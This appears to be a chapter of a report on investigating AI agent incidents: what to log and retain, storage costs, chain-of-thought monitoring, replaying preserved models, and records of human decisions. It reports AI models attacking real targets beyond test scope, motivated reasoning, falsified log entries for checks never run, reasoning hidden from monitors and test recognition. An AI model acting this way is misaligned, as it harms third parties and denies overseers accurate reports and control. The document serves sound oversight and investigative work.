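After the Hugging Face incident, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Fortune (2026) reported on the letter in September, after news that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki. According to Ryan, the company refused to answer. The investigators could not have answered in its place, because the agreement had excluded that question.

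## Logs of what the system did

The investigators at OpenAI had about 1,300 transcripts and still had to estimate when each action took place. Nobody can reconstruct a missing timestamp with much confidence, so whoever runs an AI system has to decide what it will log before the system goes into service.

### Six layers of records

An agent consists of several programs that pass text to one another, and any of them can introduce a fault. Recording every component, as Ezell and colleagues advise, produces six layers for the hospital agent:

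| Layer | What it would show about the outage | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Model inputs and outputs | What the agent had read when it chose the fix | Deployer; sometimes the developer, for a short time |
| Written reasoning | What the agent wrote about the fix before installing it | Developer, which may give the deployer only a summary |
| Tool calls and results | The exact commands, the servers' replies and any error messages | Deployer, hospitals, makers of the tools |
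| Scaffold components | Whether a filter removed a warning, or a memory note left something out | Deployer |
| Permissions and approvals | Whether the agent needed a technician's consent, and who gave it | Deployer, hospitals |
| Network and cloud records | Which machine connected to which, and when | Cloud provider, hospitals |

The first layer has to include everything the model was working from at each step, which engineers call its *context*. This includes the user's request, the system prompt, earlier messages and whatever the agent has looked up. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) pooled the advice of 23 experts on what to record when someone attacks an agent. It recommends that companies store the full context, because an attacker's instruction may be present only briefly and leave no trace afterwards.

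Ezell and colleagues want to know each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. At the hospitals, that would mean a list of running services before the fix and another after the restart. Low-level records can also be hard to interpret. A browser may record only that the agent clicked a certain spot on a page, when the investigator needs to know that it clicked "approve". Pustozerova and colleagues would like software to translate such records into descriptions of what the agent did, though they regard this as an open research problem. A deployer that uses such software should also keep the raw entries in case the translation is wrong.

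The same experts distinguish the autonomy a design allows from the autonomy an agent exercised at the time. If each entry in the hospital agent's log had included the approval rule in force, anyone reading the log could have seen that the rule changed on day −44.

Network and cloud records are crude, but an agent usually can't alter them. About 7% of the transcripts in the 2026 case contained false entries, and comparing transcripts with a separate record of connections is one way to catch entries for checks that never took place.

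Different parties hold different layers of the logs. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Amazon processes the data of customers who use Claude through its Bedrock service. When an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, the screenshots stay with the customer, and data sent to outside tools is subject to their operators' practices.

### What every entry needs

An investigator has to match entries from different layers, which takes some labelling. Six labels are hard to do without:

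- *Time, from a synchronised clock.* Agents often run on many machines whose clocks disagree. If a hospital server's clock were forty seconds slow, its records could show the login system failing before the agent sent the command that shut it down.
- *Model and version.* A product name is too vague, because a company can switch to a new version and keep the name. Settings that affect the output belong here as well.
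- *Agent and parent agent.* An agent can start other agents to do parts of a job. The entry should identify the one that acted and the one that gave it the task.
- *User or account.* A code can stand in for the name if the deployer can look up whom it refers to.
- *Instructions in force.* The entry can give the version number of the system prompt, provided the deployer keeps every version, which the one in the hospital case did not.
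- *Data retrieved.* The log needs the text itself or a reference to a fixed version of it. A link to a supplier's web page is no use once the supplier has edited the page.

Agent identifiers could also help people outside the company that runs the agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) suggests that deployers attach an identifier to an agent's requests, so that a bank or hospital can tell which agent has contacted it. An accompanying *agent card* could list the developer, the user, and the agent's tools and permissions. A regulator who found the identifier in a hospital's records could look up the card and learn which company to call, which the families' lawyer did not work out until day 38.

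Pustozerova and colleagues add that the log of each tool call should record whose authority the agent was using. The agent may act with a person's permissions or under its own identity, and the task may have passed through several agents first. A record of that chain of delegation could clear a technician whose login the agent had used.

### How much to keep, and for how long

The smallest log contains only metadata, meaning the labels without the text, and it reveals less about patients. It could show that the agent sent a command at 2.14 a.m. without approval, but not what the agent had read about the fix. Investigators can find the causes of a single accident only if the content was also kept.

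A random sample is useful to a public inquiry, but it can also miss the runs that caused an incident. If one run at each of the forty hospitals caused the outage, and the deployer kept one run in a thousand, it would have about a 4% chance of having any of those forty transcripts.

Recording everything would collect a great deal of private information for little benefit, so Chan and colleagues suggest recording more detail as the risk rises. Ezell and colleagues favour complete records by default, but would base how long to keep them on the risk, judged by the agent's task, the tools it can reach and the information it sees. A deployer that assigns its own risk tiers has an incentive to choose low ones, and an agent's risk can change while its tier stays the same. On day −44 the hospital agent became much more dangerous, though it was still the same product. If tiers were tied to permissions,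 this change would have been caught, because any agent would move into the top tier on the day it gained the power to change a critical system without human approval.

Some harms would be discovered only after a short retention period had ended. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that screens, interviews and hires job candidates over a long time. Any bias might become clear only from the pattern of hiring across many companies, possibly after the agent had stopped running. A replacement agent may also take over its memory, in which case investigators need both sets of logs.

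Pustozerova and colleagues worry that attackers could compromise an agent so gradually that even the six-month minimum for keeping logs under European law would run out before anyone noticed. Automated alarms only partly solve this. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Retention periods vary widely, even within one company. Anthropic says that by default it does not keep the content of conversations held through its programming interface, except with its most capable models, for which it requires 30 days of retention. Transcripts from sessions on users' own machines, in apps such as Claude Code, stay available to corporate customers for six years by default. OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days and some stored conversations until the customer deletes them. Companies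 can evidently keep records for a long time when customers want them for their own use.

For the hospital agent, it would be reasonable to keep full transcripts for two years and metadata for ten, along with every run that led to a complaint. No research supports those exact figures. These periods would easily cover the near miss, and the metadata would still be available if doctors later suspected that earlier, smaller failures had harmed patients.

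### What the storage costs

A large AI service that handles one trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, would add 4 terabytes a day to its logs, or roughly 1.5 petabytes (1.5 million gigabytes) a year. The costs in the table are based on assumed prices of two cents per gigabyte per month for ordinary cloud storage, which is close to what the large providers charged in 2025, and a twentieth of that for slow archive storage. The other assumed prices are five cents per gigabyte to copy data out and $1 per million tokens for an AI model to read it.

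| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Latest 30 days, one copy | 120 terabytes | $29,000 a year |
| Latest 12 months, one copy | 1.46 petabytes | $350,000 a year |
| Second copy of the 12 months, plus a search index as large as the text | 2.92 petabytes | $700,000 a year |
| Nine earlier years in archive storage, one copy | 13.1 petabytes | $158,000 a year |
| Copying 12 months out for an investigator | 1.46 petabytes | $73,000 once |
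| Having an AI model read all 12 months | 365 trillion tokens | $365 million once |

Keeping ten years of logs, with a spare copy and an index for the latest year, would cost about $1.2 million a year, or about 0.3% of revenue if the service charged customers $1 per million tokens. Reading them would cost far more, at $1 million for a single day's logs, so investigators need the index and the metadata to find the few thousand transcripts that matter. The three investigators at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing credits on about 1,300 transcripts.

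The storage figure is probably too high for text. An agent typically sends the model its whole history again at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, a run of 100 steps sends about five million tokens, but only 100,000 of them are new. A deployer that stored each piece of text once, and noted which steps used it, would need about 2% of the space. Images would increase the storage needed, because one 500-kilobyte screenshot takes up as much room as 125,000 tokens of text.

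The hospital agent's logs are much smaller. If it runs two million times a year, with 50,000 tokens of new text in each run, a year of full transcripts takes up 400 gigabytes and costs less than $100 a year to store. The deployer is therefore very unlikely to have chosen its 30-day deletion cycle to save money.

### Zero data retention

Privacy is one reason logs may not exist. Under a *zero data retention* contract, the developer stores neither the customer's inputs nor the model's outputs once it has returned an answer. Companies that handle confidential medical, financial or legal information value this. The developer can still check each exchange as it happens. Chan and colleagues explain that real-time monitoring does not require a stored log.

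The contracts have exceptions. Anthropic may still keep flagged content for up to two years, and OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child abuse. The contracts also don't cover data from features that cannot work without storage, such as uploaded files and agents that run on the developer's own servers.

OpenAI and Anthropic both found in 2026 that checking one exchange at a time misses some dangers. OpenAI's Aleah Houze gave reporters the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). Anthropic responded by requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5. In a risk report, it predicted that this "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero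 retention" (quoted in The Next Web, *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*).

OpenAI chose a different method, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The content stays on computers that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's computers under encryption keys that only the customer holds. Software searches the content for patterns of misuse, and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic has announced a similar option that keeps activity data in the customer's own cloud account. The customer pays the cloud provider for storage and for reading, writing and moving the data.

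These designs may well protect patients and bank clients. They also make the customer the main holder of the evidence, and in the hospital case that customer is the deployer, the company with the most to hide. Under a zero-retention contract, the developer could tell an investigator whether any alerts had gone off on day 0, and of what type, but it could not supply a second copy of the transcripts to check against the deployer's. If the deployer had encrypted the transcripts and then lost the key, nobody could read them.

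Ezell and colleagues suggest strict rules on who qualifies for zero retention, mainly to reduce misuse. Developers could also require customers who qualify to keep their own logs for a stated period. The sensitive text would stay with the customer, and investigators would know where to look for it.

### What written reasoning can prove

If the hospital transcripts had survived, lawyers on every side would have read the agent's written reasoning first. If the agent had written that a warning about login servers applied only to older machines, and had then installed the fix, the transcripts would prove that the warning had reached the model and that the agent had produced a reason for dismissing it before acting. They would also give investigators a specific mistake to look for. They would not prove that the stated reason led to the command, since a model can write one explanation while something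 else in its calculations determines what it does.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be a valuable way to spot its intent to misbehave. They accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and warn that this opportunity may not last.

Research since then supports the warning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) reports that models with better basic training can work out more without writing anything down. Later stages of training can increase a model's ability to control what it writes. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026).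 Earlier models had managed problems of about six minutes at most. The institute concludes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. An expert might decide whether to install a security fix in well under 40 minutes, so a capable agent could perhaps make the same decision without writing down any of its reasons.

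If the agent's reasoning never mentions a warning, the agent may have overlooked it or taken it into account without writing about it. The log of the model's inputs shows whether the warning was there to read. Investigators could then replay the run with the warning removed or reworded to test whether it made any difference.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for writing about cheating taught it to hide the cheating. An investigator could not tell from the incident log whether this had happened, and would need the developer's record of whether training ever rewarded or penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning.

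Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI must not become more capable at the expense of our ability to scrutinise it. Investigators cannot wait for developers to accept this. A court can treat a system's written reasoning much like an employee's notes, as useful evidence that must be checked against what the system did. The reasoning deserves more weight when it counts against the company that produced it, and when the tool records match it.

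### Where good logs fail

Even if companies keep all six layers, an investigator may be unable to connect them. The command that shut down a hospital's login system might have one reference number in the deployer's log, another in the cloud provider's, and only a time in the hospital's records. A shared number that travels with each request would solve this at almost no cost, but the organisations have to agree on it beforehand. Some of them may be companies that neither the deployer nor the hospital has dealt with directly, such as the operator of an outside tool server. OpenAI warns customers that data an agent sends to such a server falls under that server's retention policy.

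Reused identifiers can make investigators confuse one run with another. Suppose the deployer calls the agents at forty hospitals "maintenance-1" and starts counting sessions from one after each restart. Several runs would then be labeled session 12, and an investigator could mistake a harmless run at one hospital for one at another where patients died. Each run needs a number that the deployer never uses again, and each agent that takes over from an earlier one needs a link to that earlier agent.

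Long runs create a different gap because a model can take in only so much text at once. When the history grows too long, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary, a step called *compaction*. The agent continues from the summary, and the original may disappear. If the customer has turned storage off, OpenAI keeps no data from compaction on its servers, so only the customer could still have the full text. Notes that an agent writes for itself raise the same problem. After the lockout on day −36, the hospital agent might have noted that a restart had fixed the laboratory system, but not that its own command had caused the failure. On day 0 it would have read only the note. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems of current agents may not support this kind of tracing. Pustozerova and colleagues propose recording every read and write and keeping a full copy of any memory that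 the agent can change.

Personal data is the hardest problem, because the law sometimes requires a company to delete it. European data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary, and a maintenance agent may come across patients' names while repairing a server. Chan and colleagues suggest giving readers summaries for most purposes and identifiable records only when an investigator shows a compelling need. The log should contain a reference number in place of each password or access token, because anyone who stole the log could use the real ones.

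Replacing names with codes in logs gives patients some protection, but it can destroy evidence. If an agent confused two patients because their names were similar, the codes would hide that similarity, and investigators could not find the cause of the mistake. A deployer that uses codes should keep the original names sealed, where the law allows it, for as long as such a mix-up might take to discover.

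## Model snapshots and the ability to rerun the system

A complete log shows what an agent read and did, but seldom why it chose one course over another. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during hacking tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. In their written reasoning, the models regularly called the real internet a simulation, so Anthropic concluded that they had attacked real targets by mistake and that the incidents were closer to operational failures. By September its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts, and Anthropic had changed its mind. It now blamed biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, and regretted making strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". The transcripts had not changed, and much of the new evidence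 came from the reruns, which are possible only while the models still exist.

### What a preserved model adds

With a snapshot, an investigator can rerun an agent to find out whether its behaviour was typical. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped at once when it realised that its target was real. When researchers reran it from points in the transcript, it kept attacking in most runs, so the transcript alone makes the model look more careful than it typically was.

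Investigators can also change one thing in a replay and keep everything else the same. Anthropic's researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how recently Claude Mythos 5 had received it. With no reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when it had taken one turn since the reminder, and in 40% when it had taken three. A court in the hospital case might want to know whether a clearer instruction from the developer would have prevented the outage, and investigators could use replays like these to estimate how likely that is.

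Two break-ins can look much alike in the logs and still have different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 had worked out that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead far less often. At one point in Mythos 5's run, evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs with or without that evidence. It gave up its original route only when told bluntly that the machine it was contacting was live on the public internet. Better instructions about authorisation might have fixed Claude Opus 4.7, but probably not Mythos 5.

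A snapshot also lets researchers examine a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while turning input into output. Anthropic used one tool that describes activations in plain language and another that scores how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. The results were weak evidence that some of what Mythos 5 wrote was more confident than its internal state. The first tool's descriptions are sometimes made up, and Anthropic's researchers trusted these methods less than reading the transcript. For now, activations can give an investigator leads, but a judge should be wary of treating them as proof.

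Earlier checkpoints can show when a behaviour first appeared. Investigators in the hospital case need at least two versions of the model, because the deployer blames the newer one for taking risks that the older one did not. If the developer deleted the old weights when it retired that version, nobody can test the claim.

### What a usable snapshot contains

The weights are the largest part of a snapshot and, in the hospital case, the only part that survived intact. Investigators need seven other things to run the system as it was:

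| Component | What it does | What goes wrong in a replay without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, as the customer used them | Determine how the model responds | There is nothing to run; a compressed copy may behave slightly differently |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into the numbered pieces that the model takes in | The model receives garbled input |
| Instructions | Set the agent's role, rules and list of tools | The agent works under different rules |
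| Scaffold version | Runs the tools, manages memory and summarises long histories | The agent sees a different history |
| Safety filters | Block some inputs and outputs | The agent takes steps that a filter would have stopped, or the reverse |
| Sampling settings | Control randomness and how long the model reasons | The behaviour appears too often or too rarely |
| Tool and environment state | Supplies the files, servers and web pages within the agent's reach | The agent reacts to a different situation |
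| Inference software | Runs the weights on particular chips | Small numerical differences change some outputs |

Apart from the weights and the environment, these components take up very little space. They go missing because engineers overwrite them, as the deployer's did on day 2. They can also change what a replay shows. Anthropic ran its tests without the filters that ship with its public products, and found that those filters would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. Investigators would have learned almost nothing about the models from a replay with the filters on, while a replay with them off would have misrepresented what an ordinary customer could experience.

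The environment is the hardest component to preserve, because much of it belongs to other people and changes every day. Researchers usually use another AI model to simulate the tools' replies. Simulation works less well when the fault was in the environment itself. A deployer of a hospital agent could save an image of a typical server, without the patient records, whenever it changes the agent's permissions.

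### Why the same input gives different outputs

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a token at random. A token's probability is proportional to exp(score ÷ *temperature*), where the deployer sets the temperature. Lower temperatures favour the top-scoring token more strongly.

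Suppose a single token decides whether the hospital agent acts on a warning or ignores it, and the token for ignoring it scores 3 points lower. The agent ignores the warning in about one run in 21 at a temperature of 1, and in about one run in 400 at a temperature of 0.5. An investigator who guessed the wrong temperature could underestimate how often the agent ignores the warning by a factor of almost twenty.

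Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the top token, doesn't remove all the variation. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total. A provider handles many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change that order. Occasionally the difference changes which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, and the texts diverge from there. In 2025 Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, reported running one model 1,000 times on the same prompt at a temperature of zero and getting 80 different answers. His team then rewrote the software so that all 1,000 answers matched, though it ran more slowly. A deployer in a high-risk setting could accept slower service so that investigators can reproduce its runs.

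For most systems, investigators will have to run the replay many times and report how often the behavior occurs. If the agent ignores a warning in one run in fifty, 25 replays have only a 40% chance of showing it at least once, and it takes about 150 to reach 95%. To tell a version that fails in 1% of runs from one that fails in 2%, an investigator would need about 2,300 runs of each. If each run has 50 steps, and every step adds 1,000 tokens to a history that the model processes again at each step, the 4,600 runs use about 6 billion tokens. At $1 per million tokens, that costs about $6,000, not including the cost of simulating the hospital's servers.

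### The AI Security Institute replays its own incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models' hacking skills, with internet access enabled and some safety filters disabled, when Claude Mythos 5 targeted people unconnected to the test. In the worst run, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it tried to get malicious code into a real developer's software project. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

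Part of the explanation was a mistake in the test environment. Some of the instructions prohibited use of the network that the intended solution required. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with that mistake. Anyone who later rebuilt the test from a description of how it was meant to work would have unknowingly corrected the mistake.

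The institute's researchers then replayed the worst run from the point where the model was about to submit its code (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They had the scaffold compact everything so far into a summary, and replaced wording in it that had described real people as simulated. Then they added up to 16 clarifications, each suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person unconnected with the test or that the model was on the real internet. From each version of the summary, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it about its situation, for example whether an attack would harm a real person. The tools were simulated and had no internet access.

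There were nine versions, with 0 to 16 clarifications in steps of two, and each model was run 25 times on each version, for 225 runs per model. In 42% of the runs across ten models, the model continued the attack or prepared to.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

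These results count against the most forgiving reading of the log, that the model made an honest mistake about who was real. The researchers also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the developer was simulated. The most common in Mythos 5's answers was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use one. Every bad argument they found supported the conclusion that let the task continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded it, but this is a hypothesis because they had no information about the training.

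Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that this would harm a real person. But when the question was only whether the developer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models. An investigator who plans to question a model like a witness should therefore ask the same question in several ways.

### How far to trust a rate

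The institute also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while none of the other six models did so in more than 8%. Two newer Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, tried it in 1% and 0.3% of runs.

In Anthropic's own simulation of one of its earlier incidents, Mythos 5 also did worst, taking a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%, many times the institute's figures. The two simulations used different tasks and counted different things, so both sets of figures could be right. A failure rate describes a model in a particular set-up, and a company's lawyers could choose the set-up that suits them. Comparisons within one set-up, such as the same run with and without a warning, are more reliable.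 Anthropic's researchers also trusted comparisons more than absolute rates, because they relied on AI models to classify the results.

Settings that seem minor can also change the results. The institute ran the 100 challenges without summarising long histories, and Claude Opus 4.8, which reasons at great length, ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model might have done worse if it had been able to finish.

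Anthropic and the institute agree that the newer models misbehaved much less, but differ over why. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, according to XenoSpectrum. The institute points out that the newer models were much more likely to write that their conduct might be under test; Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have behaved well because they recognised the test. The published evidence cannot settle this, so a developer that uses good replay results to prove it has fixed a fault should also have to show how often the model recognised the replay as a test.

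The problem is worse for GPT-6 Astra. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning correctly described the tool results as fabricated, and the institute left it out of the main analysis of the incident. If later models recognize simulations as often, investigators will need a test environment closer to the original, which is one more reason for deployers to save the original.

### What it costs to keep

A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. At the storage prices assumed earlier for logs, one copy costs about $480 a year in ordinary cloud storage and $24 in slow archive storage. Fifty checkpoints from the same training run take up 100 terabytes and cost about $1,200 a year in the archive. Resuming training from a checkpoint also requires the training software's running averages, which can make each checkpoint several times larger, but investigators don't need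 them to run the model.

Saving all activations is impractical. A model with 100 layers and 10,000 two-byte activations per layer generates 2 megabytes of activations per token. A service handling a trillion tokens a day would generate 2 exabytes daily, and storing one day's activations would cost about $40 million a month. The text from the same day would take up only 4 terabytes.

Nobody needs to store activations, because investigators can recompute them by running the recorded text back through the model's weights. The text is already fixed, so the software samples no tokens, and the results match the originals except for small rounding differences. The activations from a hospital run of 50,000 tokens would take up about 100 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Investigators can recompute activations only if someone kept the exact text, including the full written reasoning and not just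 a summary.

### Training data and reinforcement learning

Replays can show that a model tends to ignore warnings, but investigators need its training material to find out how it developed that tendency. This material is much harder to preserve than the weights.

The law is a bigger obstacle to keeping training data than size, at least for text. A collection of 15 trillion tokens takes up about 60 terabytes, which costs some $14,000 a year in ordinary storage. But training data contains personal information and copyrighted work, and a court or a settlement may require a company to delete it. When Anthropic settled a lawsuit by authors for $1.5 billion in 2025, it agreed to destroy the pirated book files it had downloaded. A developer in that position could still keep a list of each dataset's contents, its source and the filters applied to it.

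*Reinforcement learning* is even harder to rerun. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader rewards the attempts that succeed. Each task comes with an *environment*, a small program with its own tools, files and grader. A developer may use thousands of environments, and engineers repair them while training continues. Some environments call outside services that later close, and some graders are themselves AI models that the developer may retire. A copy of the code may therefore not run a few years later, but it would still show what the grader rewarded, which may be all an investigator needs. For example, the code would show whether a grader for server maintenance gave full marks for a quick fix and deducted nothing for skipped checks.

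Developers can evidently keep many records of training. To look for further incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from its reinforcement learning environments. Its researchers also examined training data going back to the Claude 4 models to find the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and found no single root cause. The reinforcement learning transcripts contained examples, but the rate did not rise during training, so the environments did not seem to reward it directly. Adding more training on good conduct reduced the biased reasoning.

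Even a developer with full access to its own records may fail to trace a behaviour to its origin, and an outside inquiry with less access can't be expected to do better. But the records can still rule out explanations. A sensible minimum to keep would be the dataset lists, the code for every environment and grader with the dates of changes, and a random sample of transcripts from each stage of training.

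### Theft, retirement and copies held elsewhere

A 2-terabyte file fits on one portable drive, and copying it over a fast connection of 10 gigabits per second takes less than half an hour. That makes weights cheap to preserve but also easy to steal, and a thief could run the model without the developer's filters. A company that deletes an old model no longer has to guard it. The danger of theft usually shrinks as a model ages, because freely available models catch up with it, but a model that is good at hacking might remain dangerous for years.

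Encryption reduces the conflict. A developer can keep a retired model encrypted and offline, store the key separately, and decrypt the model only for a supervised investigation. OpenAI stored the model behind the Hugging Face attack this way, but outside investigators had to work without it.

Retiring a model usually means only that customers can no longer use it. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of models in significant use inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Including internal models was useful because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in April 2025 that the company would keep GPT-4's weights on a special hard drive for future historians, though this was more a gesture than a policy. A promise to keep weights does not cover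 a customer's system prompt and settings, and it may lapse if the company fails, which could well happen after a disaster.

Many customers use a model through a cloud provider that runs its own inference software, and the developer may not know which version the provider was running on a given day. The deployer's contract would have to require the provider to record changes to that software.

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Nobody can then withdraw every copy, and the families' lawyer could hire an expert to run the model without asking anyone's permission. But deployers often train a published model further on their own data or compress it to save money. If the hospital agent ran on a model modified this way, the public copy would differ from it, and the version the agent used might exist only on a server that the deployer was about to wipe.

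## Records of human decisions

The deployer decided in a phone call to remove the step requiring a technician to approve the hospital agent's fixes. Rerunning the agent could show how often it installs a harmful fix without that approval, but not who removed the step, what that person knew about the danger, or whether a colleague objected.

### What to keep

Eight kinds of record show who knew what, and when:

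| Record | What to keep | What it could show about the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Every version that one person sent to another, with comments | Whether a draft warned about login systems, and who took the warning out |
| Test results | All runs, including failures and tests that someone stopped early | Whether the newer model had already broken a test server |
| Release and access decisions | Who approved each new version or permission | Who agreed to the switch on day −60 and the change on day −44 |
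| Exceptions to safety rules | The rule, the reason, the end date and each renewal | Whether unsupervised fixes began as a temporary measure |
| Warnings and objections | The original message, who opened it and any reply | Who read the technician's email |
| Board papers | Papers that directors received, and the minutes | Whether directors knew the agent worked unsupervised |
| Contracts | Signed versions, amendments and instructions to customers | Which company had to keep a person in charge |
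| Contacts with governments | Dates, names and documents handed over | What the health ministries heard about the approval step |

Drafts of a risk assessment matter because the final version contains only what the company was willing to sign. Keeping every keystroke would be pointless, so a sensible rule is to keep any version that reached a second person. The U.S. National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued in August 2026, similarly excludes rough notes that nobody circulated or relied on from federal records. But agencies must document substantive decisions, including those that officials reach orally.

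*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that AI developers document safety tests together with the underlying code and data, and every safety incident with its causes, the people involved and the response. It also recommends that they report cases in which an internal safety procedure failed or the company never adopted it. Records of these cases are the hardest to get because people seldom write up a step they skipped, as with the missing removal record at Boeing's factory.

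These files should be kept for as long as the system is in use, and perhaps for ten years after that. The Post Office Horizon inquiry was asking in the 2020s about decisions made in 1999. Storage costs almost nothing, since the files are mostly text.

### A decision record for day −44

Many companies already have most of these documents in some form. They often lack a single page that connects them at the moment someone made a choice. The deployer's page for day −44 might have looked like this, with invented details:

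| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Let the agent install security fixes at all hospitals without a technician's approval |
| Time | Day −44, 16:20; takes effect at 18:00 |
| Who decided | The engineer and the manager who agreed by phone, both by name |
| Authority | Company rules require the safety director's consent; not requested |
| Reason | 212 fixes waiting, the oldest for 19 days |
| Information used | Saved copies of the backlog report and test results; technicians refused 9 of the last 400 fixes |
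| Alternatives rejected | Keep approval for login and patient-record servers; hire temporary technicians |
| People asked for their view | Two engineers and the head of support, by name |
| Objections and answers | Head of support: no test has covered login servers. Answer: the supplier's notes are enough |
| Safety rule set aside | The developer's instruction to keep a person in charge of critical systems |
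| Who was told | Nobody outside the company |
| End date | Day −30, unless renewed in writing |
| Reopen the decision if | A hospital loses any service after a fix |
| Use of AI | An assistant drafted the backlog report |

This page would be damaging in court, especially the answer to the head of support. It would also protect the engineer, who could otherwise be blamed for a choice a manager approved. It might also have prevented the outage, because the lockout on day −36 met the condition for reopening the decision, and without a renewal the agent would have lost its new freedom a month before day 0.

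The deployer's scaffold could reject any change to the agent's permissions that lacked the number of a completed one-page record. That would link the record to the logs and stop anyone from writing it after the change. Corrections should be made as dated additions. If a company required records only for new model versions, wider permissions, exceptions to safety rules and releases after a failed test, it might complete 300 a year. At half an hour each, that is about a month of one person's work.

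### How warnings get lost

NASA had far more paperwork than the deployer, but its top officials still didn't learn that engineers had advised against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle broke apart after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. After NASA managers objected, Thiokol's managers asked for a break in the conference call, and one of them told the vice president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then reversed its advice and faxed NASA a signed recommendation to launch.

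The fax recorded the conclusion but not the engineers' opposition. The director of NASA's Marshall centre, which managed the boosters, saw it the next morning and considered the matter settled. He later testified that he would have objected to the launch if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed it. Four other senior officials, including the launch director, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that they had not known of any objections from Thiokol.

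Earlier records had failed as well. In 1985 NASA formally constrained launches because of O-ring damage, and the booster project manager waived the constraint six times in a row without the top two levels of management knowing. The booster project didn't class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it sent no anomaly reports up the chain. The commission found no mention of the O-ring problems in several inches of readiness paperwork for the flight.

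The commission learned of the argument about two weeks after the accident, when Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, spoke up at a closed hearing. It then summoned the people who had been on the call and told them to hand over their private notes as well as the official ones, according to the engineering website GlobalSpec. By then, two Marshall managers had different memories of an earlier call on the day of the argument. One remembered Thiokol recommending a delay, and the other remembered only questions.

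At the end of the main call, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Roger Boisjoly, one of the two engineers who had argued hardest, said that nobody had polled him on the final decision. The template therefore lists the people whose views the decision-makers sought, because a blank space under "objections" is weak evidence that the head of support agreed if nobody asked them.

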